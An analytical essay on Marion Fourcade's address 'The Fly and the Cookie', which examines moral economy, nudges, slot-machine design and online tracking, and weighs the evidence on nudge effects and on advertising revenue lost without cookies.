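# Marion Fourcade's "The Fly and the Cookie": alignment and unhingement in digital capitalism

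## What is the address about, and what does it mean by a moral economy?

In *The fly and the cookie* (2017), the sociologist Marion Fourcade argues that digital firms make money both by bringing people into line with a goal and by following people who stray from it. Both methods draw on feelings about what is proper and who deserves what, and change those feelings.

Fourcade uses "alignment" to mean that an institution or a market brings people's conduct, and their sense of their own worth, into line with what it requires of them. In AI safety, the word usually refers to making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. She calls making money from people's straying "unhingement". In her title, the fly stands for alignment and the cookie for unhingement. The fly is a picture of an insect inside a urinal, which improves men's aim. The cookie is the small identifier that a web browser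 stores so that a site can recognise a returning visitor.

Fourcade received her doctorate from Harvard in 2000 and joined Berkeley's sociology department in 2003. Her first book, *Economists and Societies* (2009), compared the economics profession in three countries. *The fly and the cookie* is her 2016 presidential address to the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE). Amitai Etzioni founded the society in 1989 because he was dissatisfied with mainstream economics. In SASE's retrospective on its first thirty years, he recalled complaining that neoclassical theory predicted badly and rested on an indefensible picture of human nature, and that teaching it did moral damage. The claim that economic life is full of morality was therefore uncontroversial for Fourcade's audience.

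About a thousand people came to the society's conference, "Moral Economies, Economic Moralities", at Berkeley from 24 to 26 June 2016, according to Wiegratz's report of the same title. In its call for papers, SASE distinguished people's own "moral economies" from "economic moralities", the codes of worth that markets and states build into their rules and instruments, and suggested that many political conflicts come from the gap between them. The *Socio-Economic Review* printed the address in July 2017 (volume 15, issue 3, pages 661–678). An edited French excerpt, *La mouche et le traqueur*, appeared in *Regards croisés sur l'économie* in 2018 (pages 114–125), with "unhingement" translated as *désaxement*, roughly being knocked off one's axis. The address is a theoretical essay. Fourcade mentions interviews with engineers and marketers in Silicon Valley, but she presents no dataset, and most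 of her evidence comes from other people's books.

### Bread, hunger and the right price

Fourcade starts with the English historian E. P. Thompson, who wanted to know why people in eighteenth-century England rioted over food. Other historians had treated the riots as a kind of spasm, in which prices rose, people went hungry and crowds broke things. Thompson (1971), in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, replied that hunger explains why people were desperate but not what they then did, which was often quite orderly. When tin miners broke into the granaries at Falmouth in 1727, the magistrates reported that most of those who carried off corn gave it away or sold it at a quarter of the price. Elsewhere crowds took over the market-place and "set the price" at a level they thought right.

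Such acts rested on a shared idea of how a market should run. Farmers should bring their grain to the local market in bulk and not hold it back in the hope of a better price. A bell should open the sale, and the poor should buy first, in small amounts. Licensed dealers should buy only after a second bell. Bakers and millers should earn a fair allowance, not whatever profit they could get. Actual trade had moved far from this by the period Thompson studied, but labouring people still believed in it, as did some magistrates. Thompson called their shared view of everyone's proper duties "the moral economy of the poor". Dealers who bought up local grain to sell in distant markets violated it, and people took to the streets over this as much as over hunger.

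Fourcade's summary of Thompson contains a few slips. She credits him with coining "moral economy", but Thompson (1991), replying to his critics in *Customs in Common*, traced the phrase back to at least the 1830s and quoted the Chartist Bronterre O'Brien using it against political economists in 1837. She attributes her epigraph, about the word "moral" sending "polemical blood to the academic head", to Thompson's 1971 article, but it comes from the same 1991 reply. She also calls the rioters peasants, though many were miners and cloth workers who lived on wages.

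The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave a harsher account of the same change. As Fourcade reads *The Great Transformation*, English elites made hunger the motive for work when they abolished Speenhamland, a system of poor relief that had recognised a "right to live". A man could now eat because he was able and willing to produce, rather than because he belonged to a community. Political economists justified this by presenting the price system as a law of nature, which made the market price of bread or labour the only right price. In Polanyi's account, the longing for a more protective society returned in the twentieth century as both the welfare state and fascism.

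In his 1979 lectures, Michel Foucault described this change from the perspective of government. Up to the seventeenth century, he argued, rulers treated the market as a place for doing justice, so they regulated it, required just prices and punished fraud. Eighteenth-century liberals instead held that prices form naturally when nobody interferes, and that rulers can therefore learn from prices whether their own measures are correct. If a legal maximum on the price of bread emptied the bakeries, a liberal would conclude that the maximum was a mistake, whereas an earlier magistrate might have suspected a baker of dishonesty. Foucault called the market in this role a "site of veridiction", a place where rulers can find out the truth about how they govern.

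Fourcade finds more conflict in this history than Foucault does. Thompson and Polanyi describe people who resisted, and she adds Pierre Bourdieu's studies of Algeria in the 1960s, where French colonial authorities had great trouble persuading Kabyle villagers to treat time and work as things to economise on.

### Every economy ranks people

Fourcade thinks the usual reading of these histories hides the moral appeal that markets have had in their own right. That reading separates an economy based on justice, solidarity and reciprocity from the economists' market, in which self-interest rules and prices need not be fair so long as they coordinate what people do. She cites the historian Laurence Fontaine on French nobles who set their own low prices and paid late, if at all, with gifts and courtesies. To a merchant with such customers, equal terms for everyone were a moral advance. Radicals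 from the English Levellers to the time of the American Civil War likewise hoped the market would free working people from their masters. But the market's impersonality also took away the special claims of the poor, including their place ahead of dealers. The merchant and the rioter had different conceptions of fairness.

From this she concludes that "all economies are moral economies", because all of them sort people and conduct into better and worse. She uses "moral" descriptively, for whatever a group treats as good or legitimate, whether or not it is right. She uses the plural because these judgments vary and often contradict one another. She means "economy" quite literally, since people produce and distribute morality, sometimes measure and price it, and can make money from it. The rest of the address depends on that last point.

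Fourcade had been working toward this view for a decade. In *Moral Views of Market Society*, Fourcade and Healy (2007) divided the existing debate into three camps: those who think markets civilise people, those who think markets corrupt them, and those who think markets are too feeble to do much of either because culture and institutions shape them. All three camps treat the market and morality as separate and ask which acts on the other. Fourcade and Healy favoured newer research on "moralized markets", in which scholars regard markets as moral projects in themselves and study the techniques people use to carry them out. *Moral Economy* (2016) makes a similar case for a wider concept, applying the term to whole social fields instead of to the poor alone.

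Thompson already had mixed feelings about how his phrase had spread. He wrote that he had mostly used it for confrontations over essential food, and that if values were enough to make a moral economy then "we will be turning up moral economies everywhere". He passed on a stricter test from the sociologist Charles Tilly, under which the term makes sense when people can claim a good by some right other than money and third parties will back the claim. The poor who bought before the second bell pass that test, but a cyclist who compares his times with strangers' on an app, one of Fourcade's digital cases, does not. Thompson also admitted that he had no right to patent the term, and he thought even loose uses were a gain if they led historians to study exchanges that economists had ignored.

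The anthropologist Didier Fassin argues in *Moral Economies Revisited* that Thompson uses "moral economy" in two senses. One is a system for exchanging goods, whose opposite is the free market. The other is a system of norms and obligations, which has no opposite except perhaps the norms of the masters. Fourcade keeps the second sense and drops the first. That seems a fair choice, and it is closer to Thompson than the two-economies reading is, since he pointed out that his rioters bought and sold in markets all the time and was rude about critics who thought he had denied it. But if every economy is a moral economy, we learn nothing about a particular one by calling it that. To explain it, we need to identify the particular feelings involved and show that they affect where money goes.

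### Three sentiments from Adam Smith

Fourcade draws on the historian of science Lorraine Daston and then on Adam Smith to account for feelings. Daston, writing about scientists, defined a moral economy as a web of emotionally charged values, "a balanced system of emotional forces". Fourcade likes this definition because it emphasizes what people feel but leave unstated, and because it allows feelings to conflict, whereas Thompson had required a consistent view of norms and duties. She then takes three sentiments from Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759).

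The sense of propriety is the feeling for which actions are fitting. People acquire it from one another, and it is strongest where nobody notices it. Fourcade gives the example of child labour, which outrages most people today. They would struggle to say why, because they have forgotten that earlier generations had to settle the question by argument.

Smith used "the sense of merit" to mean the feeling that someone deserves reward or punishment. People express it through esteem and contempt, condescension and respect, and what they are willing to pay. Welfare rules that make claimants account strictly for their conduct before they receive any money reflect a low judgment of the claimants' merit.

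The sense of justice is people's awareness of the gap between what they think someone deserves and what that person actually gets. Fourcade expects it to be especially sharp in a society that proclaims everyone equally worthy and then treats people unequally. She offers the populist politics of Europe and the United States in 2017 as an illustration but does not test the idea. She also reads Smith as a sociologist would, interpreting propriety through Émile Durkheim, who held that norms people have absorbed bind them more tightly than any open force.

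### From worth to price

Merit matters most for what follows, because judgments about what people deserve easily become judgments about what to charge them. Fourcade sees economic position and moral judgment as influencing each other. Poor people face blame and supervision, as if their poverty showed a fault. Sellers and lenders, in turn, charge more or give worse service to people who are already held in low regard. Her domestic example is David Caplovitz's finding from the 1960s that "the poor pay more" for a range of basic necessities.

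The other case concerns countries. Most of Latin America has difficulty borrowing on international markets in its own currencies, a problem economists call "original sin". If a government owes dollars but collects taxes in pesos, its debt becomes harder to repay whenever the peso falls. Fourcade adds that moral judgments about a country strongly affect the terms it gets, and that these judgments can contain anything from cultural stereotypes to investors' deliberate attempts to sway market opinion. She also remarks, too briefly, that less-valued participants face "a higher threshold for what counts as exploitation", meaning that onlookers tolerate terms for them that they would call abusive for anyone else. If so, low regard makes borrowing more expensive and also makes onlookers less likely to object.

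But a lender may charge one borrower less than another because the first is more likely to repay. As an invented example, suppose a lender has no costs and recovers nothing from anyone who defaults. To break even on borrowers who default with probability *p*, it must charge an interest rate *r* such that (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, which gives *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). If 2% of its trusted borrowers and 10% of its distrusted borrowers default, it must charge them about 2% and 11% respectively. Default risk alone would explain that nine-point gap, without any prejudice. If the lender charged the distrusted group 15%, the remaining four points would need another explanation, such as stigma, higher running costs or a lack of competitors.

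Fourcade does not separate risk from stigma. She reports that stigmatised people and countries pay more, but she does not compare borrowers of equal risk who differ only in how others regard them. That comparison would be hard for countries, because high interest on foreign-currency debt itself makes default more likely. Distrust can therefore help create the risk that later seems to justify it.

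Fourcade also claims that people presume relative prices reflect moral differences between those who pay them. They can presume this even when a price tracks risk exactly. For example, a man with a cheap loan may take it as a sign of his good character and his neighbour's expensive loan as a sign of bad character. Loan default rates cannot settle whether people think this way, but they are relevant to her claim that contempt itself raises prices. She supports that claim with examples but no measurements.

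## How does alignment get people to do what an institution wants?

People judge their own merit as well as other people's, and Fourcade thinks companies can use that habit. She describes two ways of bringing people into line. In the first, people pursue a score because they feel it measures their worth. In the second, someone arranges a room or a screen so that people tend to do what the institution wants, whatever they think of themselves. Many apps combine the two, and she moves between them without much warning. But they rely on different psychology, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

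### Scores, pride and factory work

Fourcade takes her examples of self-worth from family life. A teenager counts Instagram likes by the minute, a husband compares his time on each stretch of a bike ride with strangers' times on Strava, and an academic worries about her citation count on Google Scholar. Political theorists had already warned that self-tracking makes people narcissistic and turns life into constant self-improvement, but Fourcade is more interested in who profits. Someone who cares about a score comes back more often and records more, which gives the company more data. The person's market value then comes to depend on that record too.

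She compares this with factory work, where sociologists had long wondered why people who disliked their jobs worked so hard at them. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Michael Burawoy described machine operators who treated a tough job as a game, which they called "making out". Fourcade says that prestige, pride and a sense of accomplishment motivated them more than management's threats and bonuses did. Paul Willis, writing at about the same time, found that men met or beat production targets to prove to one another that they were not wimps. The same bravado had hurt them at school and so helped bring them to the factory.

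Pierre Bourdieu called this pattern the "twofold truth of labor," meaning that workers are exploited and also find their own reward in the work. No employer can control every moment, so workers always have some freedom. They can use it to go slow or sabotage the job, but they can also take pride in the work. Workers who have won the freedom to smoke a cigarette or walk about, or who have earned a privilege through skill or long service, see it as a conquest. They now have something in the job to enjoy and protect, so they pay less attention to the remaining constraints and put more of themselves into the work.

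This argument is hard to test because it can fit almost any behaviour. Workers who obey are aligned, but those who enjoy a little defiance may be too. Bourdieu wrote only that such freedom "may be the condition" of workers' part in their own exploitation. Testing this would require seeing how output changes when employers grant or remove that freedom.

Burawoy's operators also avoided turning in more than about 140% of the standard output, because they expected management to cut the piece rate if they did. Fourcade does not mention this limit, but her description of apps shows why such a limit matters. As soon as a user reaches one level, the software raises the requirement for the next. Users trade theories about the algorithm in countless chat rooms, but they have not agreed on a similar limit.

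Factory workers also needed their wages, while Strava users are unpaid. This helps Fourcade's case in one way, since pride must then provide the motivation that pay provided in the factory. But users who find a score unpleasant can delete the app. The factory studies make her mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much people post for a score and how much to keep in touch with friends.

Engineers and marketers in Silicon Valley who praised big data in public told Fourcade in private interviews that they dreaded what they had let loose on the next generation. They often tried hard to control their own children's lives online. Fourcade does not say how many interviews she did or quote from them. The remarks are evidence of what insiders fear, but insiders may overrate the power of their products.

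### A fly in the porcelain

Fourcade's example of alignment through the setting is the fly in the urinals at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. According to KPBS's *There's A Fly In My Urinal* (2009), the idea came from a maintenance man, Jos van Bedoff. As a soldier in the 1960s, he had noticed that small red dots in the barracks urinals improved the men's aim, and he later proposed etched flies to the airport's directors. A TU Eindhoven article says the manufacturer Sphinx designed the urinal with the airport in 1992. Nobody orders a man to hit the fly or punishes him for missing, but the picture catches his attention and he aims at it.

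The fly became famous when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it in *Nudge* (2008) to introduce choice architecture. Their main example is Carolyn, an invented director of school catering, who discovers that she can change what children eat by rearranging the food. She has to put it somewhere, so she cannot avoid influencing them. They define a nudge as any aspect of such an arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. They would count putting fruit at eye level as a nudge, but not banning junk food. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid.

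Thaler and Sunstein want choice architects to steer people towards what those people would themselves judge to be better, a position they call libertarian paternalism. Carolyn, who arranges the cafeteria food in their example, could also arrange it to maximise profits, but they doubt that she should, especially since she works for a school district. The companies in Fourcade's address don't work for a public body like that, and she describes them using the same technique without assuming that they mean to benefit the people they steer.

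Fourcade connects the fly with a point from Foucault's 1979 lectures. Foucault noticed that the self-interested individual, whom early liberals thought the ruler should leave alone, was eminently governable as the economist Gary Becker described him. He responds systematically to changes in his surroundings, so anyone who can change them can predict and direct what he will do. If a city charges drivers to enter its centre, for example, some of them will choose to take the bus.

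Fourcade doesn't discuss the fact that a man gains nothing by hitting the fly in the urinal, whereas a driver saves money by avoiding a road charge. Foucault's individual can be governed because he calculates what he stands to gain, but Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that someone who calculated perfectly would ignore. Her comparison still holds, because it requires only that somebody alters the setting and leaves the choice open in both cases.

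Fourcade also writes that the fly works "imperceptibly", which is only partly right. Men can see the fly, but they may miss its purpose. Secrecy does not seem essential. KPBS describes a mother who wrote "AIM" in red marker on the toilet bowl at home, and her twin boys promptly started aiming.

### Two uses for a target

Fourcade thinks most choice architectures serve to produce a profitable kind of conformity and to reveal how far each person falls short of the ideal. For people who use health trackers, regular exercise, hydration and a controlled weight are the targets, like the fly in the urinal. If a tracker gets its users to walk more, their health risks may fall, which is worth money to an insurer. The tracker also records who walked ten thousand steps and who walked only two thousand. The company can then target these customers differently and has more to show clients and investors.

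The fly at Schiphol can only get people to conform, because it keeps no record. To measure how far people fall short, a company needs browsers, cookies, servers and matching software, and users who take this equipment for granted. Fourcade uses two of Smith's sentiments to explain why people supply data. They do so partly from a sense of propriety, because it is what one does, and partly because the game engages their sense of worth.

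### Where the 80% came from

Fourcade reports that the flies reduced spillage by 80%, a figure she takes from *Nudge*. Thaler and Sunstein originally credited it to trials by the staff of Aad Kieboom, the economist who directed the airport's building expansion, but their endnote cites only a web page and a 2006 book. KPBS also attributed the number to Kieboom, and Thaler could only guess how anyone had measured it. He suggested that somebody might have soaked up the spillage with paper towels and weighed them, then done the same at urinals with flies. In the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein no longer mention staff trials and call the 80% "a number we are unable to verify".

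None of these accounts gives a method, a sample size or a raw measurement. Other writers made the figure sound more certain as they repeated it, and the sociologist Jay Livingston credited it to "a study by Schiphol's social science team". In an earlier article from the late 1990s, The Independent's *Dutch have courage to tame JFK*, a manager who planned to bring the flies to New York says that they work but gives no number.

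The Press Herald reported that Kieboom also estimated that the flies cut the total cost of cleaning the airport's toilets by 8%. The two figures are consistent if spillage accounted for about a tenth of that cost, since 80% of 10% is 8%. But both estimates come from the same manager, so neither can confirm the other.

The flies probably did some good, but the effect may not have lasted. The TU Eindhoven article suggests that the fun ends once a man discovers that the fly is fake. Schiphol's men's rooms no longer have the flies, according to SYNCHRONY's *Call for a new iconic nudge*, in which a research project invited nominations for a replacement. Fourcade uses the fly mainly to illustrate a technique, so her argument doesn't depend on the 80% figure, but the fly can't serve as evidence that the technique is powerful.

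### How much nudges change

Researchers disagree sharply about the average effect of nudges. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 67th percentile of people who were not nudged. They saw signs of publication bias, meaning that journals print successful trials more readily than failures, but judged it too mild to matter much.

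Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They averaged over many statistical models, each with different assumptions about which results went unpublished. The estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The World Economic Forum's *What is nudge theory and does it work?* (2022) reported the corrected effect as zero. That is a fair summary of the average, but it is misleading about individual nudges because Maier and colleagues also found strong evidence that effects vary, so some nudges may work well while many do nothing.

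Some of the research was unreliable as well as selective. Dorf on Law (2024) quotes the journalist Eduardo Porter on a 2012 study that led several governments to try honesty prompts on tax forms. The prompts didn't work, the researchers disowned their study, and other investigators then discovered that some of its data were fake.

DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), dealt with the missing trials better by obtaining every trial, published or not, that two large American "nudge units" (teams that design nudges for government agencies) had run. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in a comparison set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Theirs is the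 most trustworthy of the three estimates for everyday nudges because it does not depend on guesses about unseen results. However, the units mostly sent letters and messages and seldom changed a default, the option people get if they do nothing.

Defaults appear to have a stronger effect. Sunstein and Thaler write that switching from opt-in to opt-out can often raise participation by 25%. But Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), estimated from nine American workplace pension plans that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew their balances, which undid much of the early gain.

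These results count against alignment through the setting when a company needs most people to conform. A typical prompt changes what one or two people in a hundred do, far short of the "miraculous revolution" that Fourcade sees in the urinals. A very large company can still profit from such a small effect, because 1.4 percentage points among 100 million users is 1.4 million people. The company can also test many versions, keep the best and adapt it to each user, a practice that the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "hypernudge". Average effects in government trials are a poor guide to how well a version selected this way would work. Even so, a small gain across a huge population gives the company little influence over any one user.

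Weak effects matter much less for the other purpose, which is to reveal differences between people. Suppose a tracker prompts 10,000 customers to take a daily walk, and the share who do so rises from 50% to 51.4%. The prompt has changed the behaviour of only about 140 people, but the company now has a record of all 10,000 and can tell the 5,140 walkers from the 4,860 others. If the prompt had got everyone to walk, the record would show no difference between them. The record's value depends on what it predicts, which nudge trials do not test.

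The trials also don't test much of what Fourcade says about self-worth. A typical trial concerns a single letter, label or default, whereas a Strava ranking influences people for months, through friends and rivals, and they return to it by choice. So neither the high averages nor the low ones are evidence for or against this part of her argument. Her support for it is still the factory studies and her own observations, which make it plausible that pride can drive people hard but don't show how large the effect is online.

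## How do firms profit when people stray from the goal?

Fourcade thinks companies can earn even more from people who act on impulse or wander off than from people who pursue a target. She is arguing against the sociologist Michel Callon, who claimed in 1998 that market devices turn people into the calculating individuals of economic theory. A price-comparison site, for example, lets a shopper compare fifty offers, which she could never do in her head. In the strong version of Callon's theory, real markets come to resemble economists' models because people use tools that economists designed.

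Fourcade agrees that new devices have extended calculation, even into intimate parts of life. But companies build them to make money, and a company can sometimes make more by preventing its customers from calculating. She writes that people are "much more profitable as unhinged deviations than as formatted clones". She cites the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who call it "phishing for phools" when sellers trick people into buying against their own interests.

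Fourcade and Callon disagree less than they seem to, because someone is still calculating in all of her examples. A casino's designers know the odds of every bet, even if the gambler has stopped thinking about them. Callon's account is wrong only if it implies that devices make everyone in a market better at calculating. Fourcade gives no figures for "much more profitable", so that comparison is a hypothesis.

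### Slot machines and phones

Fourcade's main example is *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas. Designers built slot machines that people could sit at comfortably for hours. They calibrated the wins to keep gamblers betting and adjusted the surroundings to help them retreat into "the zone", where they bet mechanically, as if under hypnosis.

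Comfort is worth money to a casino because comfortable players stay longer. As an invented example, suppose a machine pays back an average of 90 cents on every dollar, and a woman bets a dollar 600 times an hour. She loses an average of 600 × (1 − 0.90) = 60 dollars an hour. If the casino can get her to stay for four hours instead of one, it makes about 240 dollars from her without changing the odds. If she did this sum before each bet, she would see no financial reason to play, though she might still think the fun was worth the money.

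In Fourcade's telling, the gambler walks out penniless, blames herself and signs up for more Gamblers Anonymous meetings. Other people may blame her too, forgetting that a whole industry has worked to encourage the weakness they condemn. Judgments about merit therefore help the casino, because people who blame the gambler's character are less likely to blame the machine. Fourcade ends the address by adapting a famous line of Thompson's, saying she wants to rescue the slot-machine addict and the "Instagram compulsive" from "the enormous condescension of the present".

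Fourcade takes the comparison with phones from Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist. Harris wrote in 2016 that app designers use "variable intermittent rewards", which arrive only sometimes and unpredictably. People who open Instagram may find ten new likes or none, so they always have a reason to look again. Other apps offer a win over a rival, a returned favour or an occasional 10% discount.

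But a casino takes the gambler's money directly, while a free app gets only the user's time and data, which are worth nothing to the company until somebody pays for them. Fourcade argues that the phone has become "a vast personality questionnaire" that lets a company compare and classify its users. She returns to the example of the urinal to explain how this could make money.

### From the fly to the tracker

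The fly at Schiphol records nothing, so the airport gains only cleaner floors. Fourcade then imagines a urinal with a game. Sega had installed such a game, called Toylets, in Japanese urinals by 2011. Sensors measure the player's performance, and a screen above the urinal displays it. The machine keeps individual scores and ranks visitors from the most accurate to the most careless, and a player can save his results on a USB drive and upload them to a website. A bar might pay for this to amuse its customers, but the scores would be of little use to anyone else unless the machines could identify each man and share his record with other systems.

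Suppose a man's aim predicts how reliable or obedient he is. Lenders and employers would then have a reason to buy his score, even though they don't care about clean floors. A lender could offer accurate men cheap loans, charge careless men more, and profit from both groups, which is why Fourcade says that both virtue and failure become profitable at this stage.

She admits that this is far-fetched and mostly a metaphor. But she notes in a footnote that many people believe in the Stanford marshmallow test, which supposedly reveals a child's capacity to delay gratification. She suspects that if people thought urinal accuracy predicted who would repay a loan, several start-ups would already be trying to install the sensors. Belief would be enough to create this market, because the seller would already have its fee by the time a lender lost money on a useless score.

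In the last version, the airport hardly cares about the man's aim. When he hits the fly, he sets off a tracker that uses his phone to follow him around the airport, perhaps all the way to his destination, and report back. The airport's record now includes where he went and what he stopped to look at. A watch shop might pay to advertise to a man who had spent ten minutes at a rival's window. Fourcade says Facebook and Google essentially work like this, and she calls it a regime of "unhingement" because the value lies in following people's desires and habits wherever they lead.

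On the web, companies can track people with third-party cookies. When someone opens a news page, her browser may also request an advertisement from another company's server. That server sends back a cookie containing an identifying number, which the browser stores. If she later visits a shoe shop's site that uses the same advertising company, the browser sends the number again, and the company can tell, without knowing her name, that the same browser visited both sites. Once it works with enough sites, it can build a long history of her browsing and charge advertisers more to reach her.

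### Stackup and economic morality

While writing the address, Fourcade received a note about Stackup, a Chrome extension that measured how long people spent reading online. Teachers used it to set reading goals and check whether pupils met them. At this point it resembled the fly, because it gave pupils a target and might have got some to read more.

Stackup's makers also suggested that users show their logged hours to employers and college admissions offices as evidence of "passion" and "engagement". They thought of the product as a kind of credit score for curiosity and learning skills, which an employer might pay for to help it choose between applicants. Even if the start-up failed, it would still have its collection of personal records to sell.

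Fourcade thinks the more valuable asset was the extension's place in the browser, where it could silently record what people did when they strayed from their reading. Advertisers might pay for that record, as they do for other browsing histories. But she is describing what such a company could do, and gives no evidence that Stackup sold anyone's records or that an employer ever used its scores.

Fourcade uses Stackup to introduce the term "economic morality", a standard of personal worth that somebody built to make money and that people come to hold as their own. A pupil has adopted the standard if she feels ashamed of a low total that nobody else will see, but not if she logs her hours only to satisfy a teacher. Fourcade predicts that users would feel this shame but does not report any who did.

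She also says the standard would be "entirely crafted for economic purposes", which seems too strong. Schools admired keen readers long before Stackup. But the company did choose what would count as reading, and its browser extension would give no credit to a pupil who spent the weekend with a printed novel.

### Two processes or three?

Fourcade's urinal example contains three ways of making money: improving men's aim, scoring it and following the men afterwards. Her title names only two processes, alignment and unhingement, and she is inconsistent about where scoring belongs. When she first outlines her argument, she groups the sorting of people with unhingement. When she discusses health trackers, she treats measuring people's distance from an ideal as part of alignment. In the urinal example, she puts scoring in a separate regime, "value extraction", and uses "unhingement" only for following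 the men afterwards.

Another difference is that scoring needs a goal and tracking doesn't. A man can miss only if he has a target, but tracking his walk from the toilets to the bookshop would be just as useful if he had no goal. In the abstract of her French excerpt, Fourcade defines unhingement as following people when they deviate from the system's rational goals. Because that definition depends on a goal, it describes a bad score better than it describes tracking.

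The word "unhinged" causes another problem because Fourcade applies it to both compulsion and ordinary wandering online. A woman who reads the news, checks the weather and then compares washing machines may be calm and rational throughout, and may also be a very good prospect for an appliance shop. Firms can therefore profit from tracking even when nobody behaves irrationally. This woman is the kind of calculating shopper that Callon had in mind, so Fourcade's objection to him depends on compulsive cases like the gambler.

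The gambler, however, is both aligned and unhinged. She sits where the casino wants her for as long as it wants, and she loses control of her spending. Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different goals, since her conduct matches the casino's goal and defeats her own. But then the casino profits because she does what it wants at her own expense, not because she strays from its goal.

The two categories overlap, and one of them contains very different things, which weakens the argument as a classification. This does less damage to the broader claim that companies can profit from people who miss a target or never had one. But evidence about compulsion cannot show that tracking is profitable, and evidence about tracking cannot show that compulsion is. Schüll's study supports the claim about compulsion in casinos. Harris extends that claim to phones by comparison, without measuring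 anything. The evidence on tracking is much better because economists have compared what advertisers pay with and without it.

### What advertisers pay to follow people

Estimates of how much websites would lose without cookies vary widely. Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*, list earlier results of 8%, 18%, 38.5% and 52%. Some of the variation comes from who the researchers compared. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues also found 52% lower prices for users without behavioural advertising. But according to AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue*, their study looked at the 0.23% of people who had opted out. Such people are unusual, and advertisers might have paid less for them anyway.

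Random assignment avoids this problem. The 52% in Miller and Skiera's list comes from a 2019 experiment in which Google disabled third-party cookies at random. Google reported a larger average loss, 62%, for news publishers. Google had an interest in the result because it sells much of the advertising that relies on cookies.

A later experiment gave outsiders access to the data. Google randomly assigned some Chrome users to keep third-party cookies, lose them, or lose them and get its Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools for advertising without such cookies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversaw the test. With one of the tools, Chrome worked out a user's broad interests from her browsing history and shared them with advertisers, but not which sites she had visited.

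*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) analysed more than 200 million ad impressions (single showings of an ad) from over 5,000 publishers in this experiment. Publishers lost 29.1% of their revenue without cookies, and the Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of that loss. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* reports that in the version later published in *PNAS*, the loss was about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union. At the worldwide rate, a site that earned $10 from a batch of ads with cookies would earn about $6.50 without them and $6.64 with the Sandbox. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped to fund the research. PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results* reported a similar figure from the CMA's own summary of industry tests, in which revenue per impression was around 30% lower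 even with the Sandbox available.

Kobayashi attributed the Sandbox's poor result partly to how few companies had adopted the tools and partly to slower ad loading. Broad interests might have been worth more if the whole industry had used them, so the result does not prove that advertisers need a detailed history of each person.

Evidence from Apple's cookie block suggests that the losses may also shrink over time. In September 2020, Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, studied 100,000 randomly chosen ad impressions from one Monday in each of 21 months, nearly all shown to people in the United States. They compared changes in iPhone and Android ad prices over the same period. The block lowered iPhone prices by only 1.2% on average, and the gap had closed by about June 2021.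 Meanwhile, prices for desktop users, most of whom advertisers could still track, temporarily rose by 3.7% relative to prices for Mac users on Safari.

That 1.2% probably understates the initial damage, because it weights all websites equally and the larger sites lost more. Kircher and colleagues also measured the price of each ad, not a publisher's total income. Still, their results help explain why the Chrome experiment produced such a large loss. Johnson reports that the users who kept their cookies made up only 1% of traffic, and those who got the Sandbox 0.75%. Advertisers could spend their money on everyone else in Chrome, so they had little reason to find another way to reach the few users without cookies. Apple's block affected every iPhone, which gave the industry a much stronger incentive to find substitutes. Kircher and colleagues think it did find them, but they infer this from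 the recovery in prices and did not observe the new methods directly.

The 35% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a publisher loses on an untrackable reader when most other readers can still be tracked, but a poor estimate of what would happen if nobody could be tracked. Advertisers do pay more for people they can follow, which supports Fourcade's claim that following people is profitable. But these studies don't show that impulsive people are worth more than careful ones. Advertisers also use cookies to limit how often someone sees the same ad and to check whether she bought the product afterwards, and both are useful even when customers are entirely rational. And the studies measure publishers' revenue, not the profits of Google or Facebook.

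### Does the data have to work?

Advertisers could be paying too much. In *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, Törnberg (2025) argues that personal data makes money mainly because investors and advertisers believe in its power. He cites research suggesting that companies' data about people are often wrong, that most online ads are never seen, and that the ones people do see may have no significant effect on sales.

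Törnberg thinks that acting on such beliefs can make them look true. Uber's investors believed that its technology would make taxi rides cheaper, so they gave it enough money to sell rides at a loss. The low fares attracted passengers, and this growth seemed to confirm the belief and brought in more investment. He adds that critics who warn of the platforms' power to control behaviour may help the platforms, because investors take the warning as a sign of future profit.

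Törnberg goes too far when he writes that there is "little empirical evidence that targeted advertising actually works". Kircher and colleagues cite research in which a European privacy directive made online ads less effective, and another study in which conversions (the share of people who do what an ad asks) fell by 7.5% after Apple restricted tracking in apps. In *Privacy settings and ad perception* (2026), users found Sandbox ads less relevant than cookie-based ones and were less inclined to buy. These studies don't show that the extra sales justify the higher price of targeted ads, so the ads may work somewhat and still be overpriced.

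Much of Fourcade's argument would still hold if Törnberg were right. She writes that moral judgments can become "sources—or at least expectations—of economic profit", and a company that sells ads earns the same amount whether or not the advertisers are mistaken. But she also says that the market increasingly "knows" things about people that they do not know about themselves. That claim depends on accurate data, and the prices advertisers pay are not enough to establish it.

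### Third-party cookies in late 2026

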